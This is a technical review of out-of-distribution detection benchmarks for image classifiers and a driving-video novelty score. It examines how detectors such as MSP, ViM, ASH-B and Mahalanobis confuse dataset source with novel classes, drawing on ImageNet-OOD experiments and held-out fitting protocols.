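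$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ood}}[\log p_{\theta_b}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{id}}[\log p_{\theta_b}(x)]$$

This is positive only if the background model assigns higher probability to the outliers than to the ID images, as one would expect when the outliers are digits on a black background. If the outliers had busier backgrounds than the training data, it would be negative, and the correction would shrink the gap.

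Serrà and colleagues correct an image's probability without a second trained model, by comparing it with how well an ordinary compression program can compress the image. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets both methods as tests against a stand-in for the outlier distribution. In the compression method, an image's probability under the stand-in is proportional to $2^{-L(x)}$, where $L(x)$ is its compressed length in bits. Both methods thus make an assumption about how outliers look that has nothing to do with classes.

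Results that Tack and colleagues collected from earlier papers suggest how much difference such a correction makes. All the models were trained on CIFAR-10, and the figures are AUROCs.

| Score | SVHN | TinyImageNet, resized | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, probability alone | 8.3% | 64.2% | 52.6% |
| PixelCNN++, corrected for compressibility | 92.9% | 58.9% | 53.5% |
| Glow, probability alone | 8.3% | 66.3% | 58.2% |
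| Glow, corrected for compressibility | 95.0% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, the correction added 85 points on SVHN but less than one on CIFAR-100, so results on SVHN alone would suggest the problem was solved. With Glow, it added 15 points on CIFAR-100, so the correction can also help with new classes from the same source, but the gain depends heavily on the model.

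### Networks without any training

Yang and colleagues attached seven common detectors to five untrained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with random weights. They argue that nothing is in-distribution for an untrained network, so a well-behaved detector should score an AUROC of about 50% on any test set.

They used ImageNet as the ID data and compared it with four kinds of image:

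| Test images | Class | Result with untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Severely blurred ImageNet images | Known | Ranked as OOD (AUROC above 50%) |
| ImageNet images with severe noise | Known | Ranked as ID (AUROC below 50%) |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | Known | Tended to rank as ID |
| ImageNet-OOD | Novel, from the same larger collection | About chance |

Two other architectures, DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet-50, gave the same picture, except for the ViM detector on DenseNet-121.

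A plausible reason is that many detectors treat strong activations as a sign of familiar data. A random filter compares nearby pixels using arbitrary weights. Its response weakens when blur makes those pixels more alike and strengthens when noise makes them differ. The ranking therefore depends on the image's texture and the scoring formula, and requires no information about classes.

Whether anything is in-distribution for an untrained network depends on the detector. ViM, for example, also uses statistics of the training images' features, so even with a random network it can compare a new image with ImageNet. Blurred images do differ from ImageNet's, so for such a detector a score above 50% on blur is less clearly an error. The score still can't reflect learned classes, because the network has learned none.

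Training can also reverse the effect. Untrained networks tended to rank ImageNet-R as more ID than ImageNet, while trained networks ranked it as more OOD. At the same threshold, MSP discards 41.9% of correctly classified ImageNet-R images but only 18% of correctly classified ImageNet images. An untrained network's biases are therefore a poor guide to how a trained one will behave, even though both react to changes that don't alter the class.

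None of the four test sets pairs novel classes with an unrelated source, so the experiment doesn't show how an untrained network would score on a cross-dataset benchmark. It does give a reason to trust ImageNet-OOD more than the resized LSUN images. Untrained networks gain nothing on ImageNet-OOD, so a detector that does well on it must use something the network learned.

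## What happens to scores when known and novel classes share a source?

The novel classes in ImageNet-OOD and the known classes in ImageNet-1K both come from ImageNet-21K, so recognizing a picture's source should help a detector little. Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on this set and on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from Flickr. The best detector on OpenImage-O beat MSP by 5.5 AUROC points there but did slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD. Pavuluri and colleagues found a bigger contrast in driving video. Their model had an AP of 89% when the clips came from three datasets and 29% when all came from one.

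### Choosing 637 novel classes

ImageNet-21K follows WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, with "microwave" under "kitchen appliance", for example. ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K share one collection procedure. Yang and colleagues chose the novel classes in five steps:

1. They removed the 1,000 known classes and every class above or below them in the tree. A picture labelled "frozen dessert" may show ice cream, which is a known class.
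2. They removed the classes under "organism", because WordNet sorts living things inconsistently. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, for instance, but doesn't sit above "cattle" in the tree. This left 5,074 candidates.
3. Checking every candidate against every known class would have taken five million comparisons. They therefore kept only sister classes, which share a direct parent with a known class, as "coffee maker" does with "microwave". That left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs.
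4. They looked at example images for these pairs and picked 1,000 classes that they could tell apart from the known ones. Violas and violins, for example, are too similar to distinguish unless they are side by side.
5. They removed classes that would count as known under a broader reading of the known classes, as a cat does if "dog" stands for animals in general. They also inspected the 1,000 images whose network features were closest to those of ImageNet-1K images. At this stage they dropped "aqualung", because nearly all its pictures show scuba divers, a known class.

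The resulting set has 31,807 images in 637 classes, such as amphora, stapler and falafel. It has no animal classes, although ImageNet-1K has hundreds, so it mostly tests for new objects and foods rather than new species. The novel images also went through an extra round of selection by hand, so the known and novel images were not collected in exactly the same way. Untrained networks scored about chance on the set, which suggests that this selection had no strong effect on the images' texture.

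### Most of the gains over MSP disappear

Yang and colleagues ran the detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Max-Logit uses the highest logit without the softmax, and Energy combines all the logits into one number. Max-Cosine measures how closely an image's features point in the direction of a class. ReAct clips unusually strong activations, while ASH-B removes weak ones and sets the rest to a single value. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the 13 networks, with the difference from MSP in points.

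| Detector | OpenImage-O | Difference from MSP | ImageNet-OOD | Difference from MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | | 79.8% | |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | +3.3 | 80.5% | +0.7 |
| Energy | 87.6% | +3.0 | 79.9% | +0.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | +1.2 | 80.7% | +0.9 |
| ViM | 88.9% | +4.3 | 79.8% | 0.0 |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | +5.5 | 79.5% | −0.3 |
| ReAct | 82.7% | −1.9 | 63.4% | −16.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | −8.6 | 64.8% | −15.0 |
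| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | −8.6 | 59.3% | −20.5 |

ASH-B drops from first place to sixth. The paper's text gives 0.7 points as the largest improvement on ImageNet-OOD, but its table shows 0.9 for Max-Cosine. Max-Cosine keeps most of its small gain, so not every detector loses most of its gain.

A separate test on one ResNet-50 gave similar results. ODIN without its input changes beat MSP by 3.4 points on OpenImage-O and by 1.2 on ImageNet-OOD. OpenMax, an older method for detecting images that belong to none of the known classes, beat MSP by 3.4 points on OpenImage-O and by 1.0 on ImageNet-OOD.

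To see where the gains on OpenImage-O might come from, Yang and colleagues looked at the pictures on which the newer detectors disagreed most with MSP. ViM tended to flag pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B tended to flag pictures that resemble text. OpenImage-O seemed to have more of both than ImageNet-OOD. But Yang and colleagues showed only the 12 most extreme cases from each dataset. These can suggest a cause, but we can't tell from them how much of the gain it explains.

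Even the small gain that Max-Logit keeps doesn't come from giving novel images more suspicious scores. If a classifier gets a share $a$ of the known images right, its detector's AUROC splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first part compares novel images with correctly classified known images, and the second compares them with misclassified ones. The two AUROCs are 86.9% and 54.7% for MSP, and 86.3% and 61.8% for Max-Logit. With an accuracy of 76%, typical of a ResNet-50, the total is 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for Max-Logit. Compared with MSP, Max-Logit's total loses about half a point from the correctly classified images and gains 1.7 points from the misclassified ones.

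This improves new-class detection, because a misclassified dog still belongs to a known class and the detector should accept it, but it worsens failure detection. When Yang and colleagues counted misclassified images as OOD, MSP outperformed Max-Logit on ImageNet-OOD, 86.9% to 84.1%.

The averages may hide differences between networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard recipe, then declined slightly. The decline was large for some detectors, including ReAct, and absent for others. The study didn't use ImageNet-OOD, but its results suggest that choosing different networks could change the order of the detectors in the table. Training recipes alone can't explain why a detector's lead shrinks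 from one outlier set to the other, since the same 13 networks produced both columns.

### Known classes can look more novel than novel ones

ImageNet-OOD can also be used to compare novel classes from the familiar source with known classes from an unfamiliar one. The invented Detector 2, which reacts mostly to the source, had an AUROC of 11% on this comparison. Yang and colleagues took their known-class images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 black-and-white sketches of each ImageNet-1K class. A good new-class detector should rank the ImageNet-OOD images as more OOD than the images from all three datasets.

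| Detector | Against ImageNet-C | Against ImageNet-R | Against ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Max-Logit | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ViM | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ReAct | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

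All nine detectors score below 50% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The nearest-neighbour detector ranks a sketch of a known class as more OOD than a photograph of a novel one almost three-quarters of the time. MSP, the simplest of the nine, makes the fewest such errors on both datasets.

Some of these rejections help catch mistakes, because the networks misclassify many of the sketches. When scored on catching mistakes, MSP has an AUROC of 76.8% on the sketch comparison. But the detectors also reject images that the classifier gets right. At a threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, ViM rejects 85.3% of the correctly classified ImageNet-C images, compared with 22.2% of the correctly classified ImageNet-1K images. MSP rejects 53.6% and 18%, respectively.

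A sketch differs from a photograph far more than photographs from two cameras differ from each other, so the low values could simply reflect very large changes in appearance. Yang and colleagues therefore tried to compare changes of similar size. They used a separate network, trained without labels on Flickr photographs, to measure how far each ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD image lies from the nearest ImageNet-1K image. They divided each dataset into 100 groups of images at similar distances, calculated each group's AUROC against ImageNet-1K, and fitted a line for each dataset:

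$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{distance}$$

For Energy, the 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$ was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals for the two datasets also didn't overlap for ViM and ReAct, but they did for MSP. At the same measured distance, the newer detectors, Energy, ViM and ReAct, responded more strongly to a known class in an unusual style than to a novel class.

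The value $\alpha$ is the height of the line at a distance of zero, so comparing it between two lines can mislead if their slopes differ. This matters less for Energy and ViM, whose confidence bands did not overlap over the distances shown. A more basic problem is that the distance is computed from one network's features. Networks differ in how much they retain of an image's processing and content, so another network might match the images differently.

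The zoomed ostrich shows the same contrast in a single picture. All four methods scored the original picture as less OOD than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After the zoom, that figure fell to 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct, but only to 83.7% for Energy and 95.3% for MSP.

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) generalizes these earlier results, stating that OOD detection is more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and takes known and novel classes from one dataset for that reason. This rule is too broad, because which shift matters more depends on the size of each. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), most detectors that work on an already trained classifier had AUROCs of only 54% to 59% on two sets close to ImageNet: ImageNet-V2, a second test set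 whose makers imitated the original collection procedure, and GenImage, which contains AI-generated pictures. Most of these detectors reached about 74% to 76% on ImageNet-C. A mild change of source may thus have much less effect than a new class.

### Are the novel classes in ImageNet-OOD simply harder?

MSP scores 4.8 points lower on ImageNet-OOD than on OpenImage-O. Harder classes could easily cause a drop of that size, as a later experiment with CLIP shows. CLIP can classify images by comparing them with written class names, so researchers can change the known classes without retraining it. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested MCM, a CLIP-based detector that computes its score the same way as MSP, on ImageNet-OOD. Its AUROC was 78.3% with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes and 90.3% with a random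 100 of them. The known and novel images came from ImageNet both times, so a change of source can't explain the 12-point difference.

Something besides greater difficulty helps explain why the newer detectors lose their lead. Under the normal distributions used for the invented detectors, MSP's gap between known and novel images shrinks by 18%, from 1.44 on OpenImage-O to 1.18 on ImageNet-OOD. If every detector's gap shrank by 18%, Max-Logit would score 83.1% on ImageNet-OOD, ViM 84.1% and ASH-B 85.4%, and their leads over MSP would be about as large as before. They actually scored 80.5%, 79.8% and 79.5%, so something must have affected them more than it affected MSP.

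Closeness in meaning could explain why ViM and ASH-B have a smaller lead over MSP on ImageNet-OOD than on OpenImage-O. Yang and colleagues considered only sister classes for ImageNet-OOD, so most of its novel classes are closely related to a known class, as a coffee maker is to a microwave. OpenImage-O had no such restriction. ViM and ASH-B may be better than MSP at detecting unrelated classes but no better at detecting related ones, in which case their lead would shrink even if both sets had the same source. *COOkeD* describes near-OOD datasets as having only a semantic shift and far-OOD datasets as having a large covariate shift as well. If "far" usually means both a distant subject and a different source, comparing near with far can't separate their effects.

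The ImageNet-V2 results give a rough idea of how much the source could contribute. An AUROC of 59% for known classes from a new source corresponds to a gap of 0.32. The gap on OpenImage-O is larger than the gap on ImageNet-OOD by about 0.65 for ASH-B and about 0.55 for ViM. If moving to OpenImage-O had the same effect as moving to ImageNet-V2, and if the effects added, the source would account for about half of ASH-B's difference and slightly more of ViM's, and the classes would account for the rest. The source's effect could well be larger, though, because OpenImage-O, unlike ImageNet-V2, was not designed to imitate ImageNet. Photographs of known classes collected in the same way as OpenImage-O would allow a direct measurement.

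The comparison with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch is better evidence that detectors react to appearance. Difficult novel classes could bring its AUROCs down towards 50%, because a detector that can't distinguish novel images from known ones gives both the same scores. An AUROC below 50% means that the known-class images tend to receive higher OOD scores than the novel ones. Closeness in meaning can't cause that without some reaction to the drawings and sketches. However, this only shows that the detectors react to a large change of style, not that they react to the milder differences between OpenImage-O and ImageNet.

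*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* offers another reason for low scores on new classes. A classifier learns only to tell its known classes apart, and the paper argues that its uncertainty about which known class to choose is the wrong quantity for detecting a new one. A coffee maker may look so much like a microwave to the network that it has little uncertainty about the label. This could explain why no detector exceeds 81% on ImageNet-OOD. It doesn't explain why ASH-B has a large lead on one outlier set and none on the other, unless the novel classes in the two sets also differ in how uncertain they make the classifier.

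### A later detector shows the reverse pattern

The experiments with CLIP also show that gains don't always shrink when the source is shared. LogitGap, a detector proposed by Liang and colleagues, subtracts the average of the next-highest logits from the highest one. In the version below, an automatic procedure chooses how many logits enter the average. All the detectors use the same CLIP model, and MCM replaces MSP as the baseline.

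| Detector on CLIP | OpenImage-O | Difference from MCM | ImageNet-OOD | Difference from MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 92.0% | | 78.3% | |
| Max-Logit | 88.9% | −3.1 | 78.7% | +0.3 |
| Energy | 85.9% | −6.1 | 76.8% | −1.6 |
| LogitGap | 92.7% | +0.7 | 80.3% | +1.9 |

LogitGap gains more on ImageNet-OOD than on OpenImage-O, perhaps partly because a detector already at 92% has less room to improve. Max-Logit changes even more. It was 3.3 points ahead of the baseline on OpenImage-O with the convolutional networks, but is 3.1 points behind with CLIP.

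CLIP was trained on captioned web images rather than ImageNet's labelled training set, so its features may not be especially adapted to ImageNet's pipeline. That might be why a change of source favours different detectors here. But CLIP's baseline falls by 13.7 points between the two sets, almost three times as much as MSP's did on the convolutional networks. If CLIP's features really aren't adapted to ImageNet's pipeline, such a large drop suggests that OpenImage-O's classes are easier to detect. This isn't conclusive, because CLIP's features retain a lot of information about processing and could still differ between ImageNet and OpenImage-O for that reason.

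### Which driving clips deserve review?

Pavuluri and colleagues count clips as worth reviewing when they show events such as reckless driving or unexpected manoeuvres. These clips needn't contain a novel class, since cars and pedestrians are familiar classes even when they behave dangerously. The study therefore tests whether a difference in source can inflate a novelty score, but not whether the score can detect new classes.

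The method starts with V-JEPA 2, a video encoder from Meta that turns short pieces of video into lists of 1,024 numbers called embeddings. The researchers hid half the patches in each two-frame piece and trained a small network to predict the embedding of the complete piece from that of the masked one. They trained this predictor on unlabelled nuScenes clips only and left the encoder unchanged. If $z$ is the true embedding and $\hat{z}$ the prediction, the novelty score is

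$$1 - \cos(\hat{z}, z)$$

averaged over the clip. It is high when the prediction points in the wrong direction.

This score had an AP of 89% on the mixed test, in which 22 of the 32 review-worthy clips came from Waymo and BDD100K. The next table shows its results when all clips came from nuScenes. The larger pool has 437 clips, and the smaller test has 83 clips from other scenes, 20 of them review-worthy. The supervised probe is a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings with review labels.

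| Score | AP, 83 clips | AUROC, 83 clips | AP, 437 clips | AUROC, 437 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of review-worthy clips | 24.1% | | 21.3% | |
| Prediction error | 28.8% | 53.3% | 31.5% | 62.4% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 30.2% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 63.6% |
| Supervised probe | 49.9% | 66.3% | 41.1% | 66.2% |

In a set this small, the chance level of AP is slightly higher than the share of positives. With 20 positives among 83 clips, random orders average about 27.8%, so the prediction error's 28.8% is practically chance. In the larger pool, random orders average about 22%, and the score's 31.5% is clearly better. The AUROC of 62.4% also suggests a weak signal. With only 20 positives, the AUROC on the smaller test has a standard error of seven or eight points, so the two results are compatible. The score seems to find review-worthy clips within nuScenes slightly better than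 chance, but far less well than the mixed test suggested.

Changing the frame rate or the clip length left the AP between 25.6% and 27.3%, and training on five times as much data brought it to only 28.0%. All of these scores are below the 30.1% AP of a predictor with random weights.

The same score separated Waymo and BDD100K clips from nuScenes clips with an AUROC of 96.5%, averaging 0.103 for the outside clips and 0.027 for nuScenes. A linear classifier trained to recognize the source from the embeddings reached 100%, so the difference between the datasets was easy to find. Another baseline, which measures how much masking changes the embedding without using a predictor, had an AUROC of only 45%, so the predictor evidently became sensitive to the source through its training on nuScenes. Pavuluri and colleagues suggest that the typical look of a dataset is a large and consistent part of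 an embedding, so learning to predict it reduces the training error more than learning to predict rare events does.

### Differences between the two driving tests

The nuScenes test has a smaller share of positives, which lowers AP even for an equally good ranking, but this explains only part of the fall. If each routine clip in the mixed test counted 3.15 times, positives would make up 24% there too. By the same argument about precision as for the pixel mixture, an AP of 89% would then still be at least 72%, far above 28.8%. Chance variation in a test with 20 positives could move the AP by several points, but hardly by 40.

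The positives also differ. For the mixed test, the researchers looked for clearly review-worthy clips in the outside datasets, whereas two annotators labelled ordinary nuScenes clips for the other test. The second group may contain more borderline cases and labelling errors. Even the supervised probe, which used labels, had an AP of only 49.9% on these clips, so probably no simple score could have reached 89%. Harder positives could therefore explain much of the fall in AP.

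They don't explain the separation of the sources so easily, but that result also has a weakness. Pavuluri and colleagues used the outside datasets only to supply review-worthy clips, and don't report including routine ones in the source comparison. If all the outside clips were review-worthy, the 96.5% comes from comparing review-worthy clips from Waymo and BDD100K with nuScenes clips, and could partly reflect the events in the clips. The weak results within nuScenes make this unlikely as the main explanation, unless the events in the outside clips were much more dramatic. Scoring routine Waymo and BDD100K clips would settle the question. If they score as high as the review-worthy clips from those datasets, the predictor is reacting to the source.

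The mixed test also includes a small comparison within one source, between its 10 review-worthy nuScenes clips and the routine nuScenes clips. The study doesn't report how those 10 ranked. Recognizing the source alone would be enough to reach an AP of about 90%, so the reported 89% isn't evidence of any ability to find them.

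## Does a gain on one outlier dataset carry over to another?

The driving predictor became sensitive to the source of its data even though it trained only on nuScenes clips. Many image detectors can also learn about the source from sample OOD images, because researchers use these to fit them, as they do with ODIN's settings. The original Mahalanobis detector combines distances from several layers of a classifier. As Lee and Kang explain in *Dataset identity, not novelty* (2026), it learns one weight per layer from ID and OOD images, so it has different weights for each outlier dataset. According to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), researchers at that time tuned most methods on samples from the same OOD dataset they used for testing.

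The usual safeguard is to fit a detector on some images from the outlier dataset and test it on others. This shows whether the detector has memorized individual images, but not whether it has learned to recognize the dataset. For example, a detector fitted on half of SVHN might learn to flag images that are smoother than CIFAR-10's. It would work equally well on the other half, which is just as smooth, but might fail on a novel class with more texture. Fitting it on more SVHN images would make the smoothness rule more precise but wouldn't fix this failure.

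### Adding a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets. A source dataset supplies the known classes, a validation dataset supplies outliers for fitting, and a target dataset supplies outliers for the test. To test MSP this way, one would:

1. Train a classifier on the source dataset.
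2. Choose the threshold on MSP that best separates source images from validation outliers.
3. Apply that threshold to new source images and to the target outliers, in equal numbers, and compute the accuracy. Chance is 50%.
4. Repeat with every permitted choice of validation and target dataset, and average the results.

Shafaei and colleagues compared tests on 308 dataset triplets with tests on 46 ordinary pairs and concluded that testing with only two datasets can give overly optimistic results. In their three-dataset test, the accuracy of existing methods approached chance as the images became larger and more realistic.

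Accuracy can also drop because the threshold is in the wrong place, even if the detector hasn't learned to recognize the validation dataset. Suppose scores have variance 1 and average 0 for ID images, 4 for the validation outliers and 1.5 for the target outliers. The best threshold for the validation outliers is 2, which gives an accuracy of 64% on the target. A threshold of 0.75 would have given 77%. The threshold doesn't affect the ranking, so the AUROC is 86% either way.

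Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, trains the classifier itself on an extra set of outliers, for which it should spread its probability evenly over the known classes. Lee and Kang list both that work and the three-dataset protocol as tests on a data source not used for fitting. They also cite Wang and colleagues' finding that the advantage of outlier exposure shrinks as the benchmark gets larger.

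### Measuring the gain that disappears

Lee and Kang's own experiments measure how much of a fitted detector's gain depends on having seen the test's outlier dataset. They used 11 public ImageNet classifiers with five outlier sets, and six CIFAR-100 architectures with six outlier sets. They split the ID test images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each outlier dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. If $\hat{s}_X$ is the score fitted on images $X$, their two protocols are

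$$w(t) = \text{AUROC}(\hat{s}_{A \,\cup\, t_a} \mid B, t_b)$$

$$h(t) = \text{AUROC}(\hat{s}_{A \,\cup\, \bigcup_{u \neq t} u_a} \mid B, t_b)$$

When SVHN is the test set, the within protocol, $w$, fits on the other half of SVHN. The hold-out protocol, $h$, fits on halves of the other five outlier datasets instead. Both test on the same images, so a harder test set can't explain a difference between them. The inflation is the average difference over the set $T$ of outlier datasets:

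$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(w(t) - h(t)\big)$$

To see whether fitting helps at all, Lee and Kang needed a good detector that uses no OOD data. They start from a classifier's features, scaled to unit length and then transformed so that the spread within classes is equal in all directions. Let $d_c$ be the squared distance from an image's features to the average of class $c$. Their reference score, VarRatio, is

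$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \text{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

VarRatio is high for an image that is far from every class and about equally far from each. With three classes, squared distances of 1, 9 and 11 give a score of −2.9, while squared distances of 6, 7 and 8 give 2.2. Multiplying all the features by a constant shifts every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, so there is nothing to tune. On ImageNet, a linear rule fitted on the same two quantities beat VarRatio by only 0.22 points on unseen outlier datasets, so VarRatio is not an artificially weak reference.

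Lee and Kang then gave the fit progressively more freedom, from adjusting a single constant, to combining up to 13 ready-made scores (called channels), to using all of the classifier's features. The channels include the distance to the nearest class and the margin between the top two logits. All figures in the table are AUROCs in percent, averaged over classifiers.

| What the fit can use | ImageNet: reported | ImageNet: held out | CIFAR-100: reported | CIFAR-100: held out |
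|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, tuned on the test's outlier dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| 2 channels, linear | 89.22 | 88.47 | 81.30 | 79.32 |
| 13 channels, linear | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| 13 channels, neural network | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| All features, linear | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
| All features, neural network | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

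On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features appears to beat the reference by 9.78 points, but the gain is only 2.52 points on an unseen outlier dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fit scores 94.51%, an apparent gain of 13.67 points, but on an unseen outlier dataset it scores 6.14 points below the reference, which requires no fitting.

The difference is even clearer at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The linear fit on all CIFAR-100 features then misses 26.2% of OOD images under the within protocol and 79.8% under the hold-out protocol, while VarRatio misses 72.7%. On ImageNet, the linear fit's miss rate rises from 5.0% to 35.3%, still below VarRatio's 41.7%.

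The number of parameters had little effect, which makes ordinary overfitting an unlikely explanation. Lee and Kang kept the 13 channels fixed and enlarged the fitted network from 13 parameters to about 540,000. On ImageNet, the inflation rose from 1.94 to 3.55 points, while the held-out AUROC fell only from 90.15% to 89.81%.

Fitting on more outlier datasets reduced the inflation. For one linear fit, which used distances to all the classes, the inflation on ImageNet was 13.65 points with one other outlier dataset and 8.33 with four. It was still falling at four, so its size depends partly on how many outlier datasets the benchmark has.

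### Tuning a single constant

OpenOOD names one outlier dataset for validation, and researchers often choose a detector's settings on it. Lee and Kang tested this by tuning the constant $\alpha$ in the score

$$\min_c d_c(x) - \alpha\,\text{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

They found that tuning $\alpha$ on the designated dataset did not inflate the results. The ImageNet AUROC was 89.40% with this tuning and 89.41% under the hold-out protocol. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 80.74% and 80.73%. They conclude that choosing a single parameter this way is sound.

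That seems right, but this comparison is easier to pass than the others. The designated dataset is OpenImage-O for ImageNet and TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100, and both are also test sets. For the remaining four or five test sets, the constant already comes from a different dataset, so they have little dataset-specific gain to lose. Tuning also had little benefit, adding 0.27 points to the reference on ImageNet and subtracting 0.10 on CIFAR-100.

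### Which known classes the outliers resemble

To find out what the larger fits were learning, Lee and Kang compared two versions of the same input. One lists an image's distances to all the classes in a fixed order, so position shows which class each distance belongs to. The other sorts the distances from smallest to largest, which hides that information.

Suppose the known classes are dogs, trucks and ships. One outlier set contains wolves, whose distances from those classes are 4, 9 and 8, in that order. Another contains tractors, whose distances are 9, 4 and 8. A detector fitted to the unsorted wolf distances might flag images that are fairly near dogs, which doesn't help with tractors. Sorting the distances from smallest to largest gives 4, 8 and 9 for both sets, so a rule learned from wolves also works for tractors.

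| Input | ImageNet: reported | ImageNet: held out | CIFAR-100: reported | CIFAR-100: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted distances | 92.05 | 88.94 | 86.85 | 80.02 |
| Unsorted distances | 98.44 | 90.11 | 92.95 | 76.12 |

The sorted and unsorted versions contain the same numbers and use the same kind of linear fit. Inflation was larger in the unsorted version for all 17 classifiers. On ImageNet it averaged 8.33 points unsorted and 3.11 sorted, and on CIFAR-100 it averaged 16.83 unsorted and 6.83 sorted. Much of the inflation therefore comes from knowing which class an outlier resembles.

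A detector with larger inflation is not necessarily worse. On ImageNet, the unsorted version still did slightly better on unseen datasets, although this order reversed in two of Lee and Kang's four variants of the experiment.

They also derive a formula for the inflation of a linear score, assuming that ID and OOD images have the same spread around their averages. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the average ID image to the average image of outlier dataset $t$, in coordinates that make this spread equal in all directions. A linear score measures position along one direction. The best direction for detecting $t$ is that of $\Delta_t$ itself, which gives a gap of $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$. Under the hold-out protocol, the fit follows the average displacement of the other outlier datasets. If that direction makes an angle $\theta_t$ with $\Delta_t$, the gap is only $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$.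 The loss is therefore

$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

A displacement of length 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 92% under the formula used for the invented detectors. The gap on an unseen dataset is 1.8 if the cosine is 0.9, which gives an AUROC of 90%, and 0.8 if the cosine is 0.4, which gives 71%. Lee and Kang measured average cosines of 0.910 for inputs that hide the class and 0.418 for inputs that reveal it. Across 274 combinations of input and ImageNet classifier, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973.

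With the formula, researchers don't have to fit the detector a second time, but they still need several outlier datasets, because the angle compares one dataset with the others. The formula can't predict the loss on a source until someone has collected images from it.

### Inflation is not a measure of acquisition artefacts

Lee and Kang attribute the inflation to dataset identity. This term covers the content of a dataset as well as its acquisition artefacts, and it would be a mistake to read the 19.8 points on CIFAR-100 as the effect of cropping and compression. What a fit can learn from outliers falls roughly into four groups:

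| | Shared by the outlier datasets | Peculiar to one outlier dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Unlike all the known classes | Resembles certain known classes |
| Data collection | Lacks the usual traces of the training data | Has its own traces of capture or resizing |

The inflation mostly reflects the loss of what is in the right-hand column, and it doesn't distinguish between the two rows. The experiment with sorted distances suggests that much of the inflation comes from resemblance to certain classes. Some inflation remained in the sorted fits, but it can't be attributed to artefacts alone, because outlier datasets also differ in how close they are to the known classes overall.

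The results for individual datasets support this reading. With unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, the inflation was highest for CIFAR-10, at 20.9 points, even though both datasets come from the same larger image collection. For the linear fit on all ImageNet features, it was highest for SSB-hard, at 15.1 points, and SSB-hard also comes from the same source as the known classes. Differences in data collection can hardly explain what those fits gained from seeing the test's outlier dataset.

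Testing on a held-out outlier dataset also does not remove the confound between novelty and source. If shrinking photographs to 32 × 32 pixels leaves a similar trace in TinyImageNet, Textures and Places365, a detector fitted on two of them can use that trace to detect the third. The gain would carry over even if the detector could not recognize new classes. The same applies to outlier exposure when the training and test outliers share artefacts.

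In their preprint, Lee and Kang test only linear fits and one kind of neural network on two benchmarks. Other fitting rules could lose more or less of their gain.

### Do detector rankings carry over?

Even without fitting on OOD data, a detector that wins on one pair of datasets may lose on another. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared MSP, ODIN, a Mahalanobis detector and one of their own on 16 pairs, with the same network architecture and fixed settings throughout. No detector beat any other on all 16. The Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 pairs, but on only 3 when the researchers used a tenth of the training data. They think that was too little data to estimate well how the features vary together, which the Mahalanobis distance requires. When both methods were tuned on OOD samples, Mahalanobis still won only 11 of the 16 pairs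 with the full training data. Some leads were fairly consistent, though. ODIN and Mahalanobis each beat MSP on 14 pairs with the full data.

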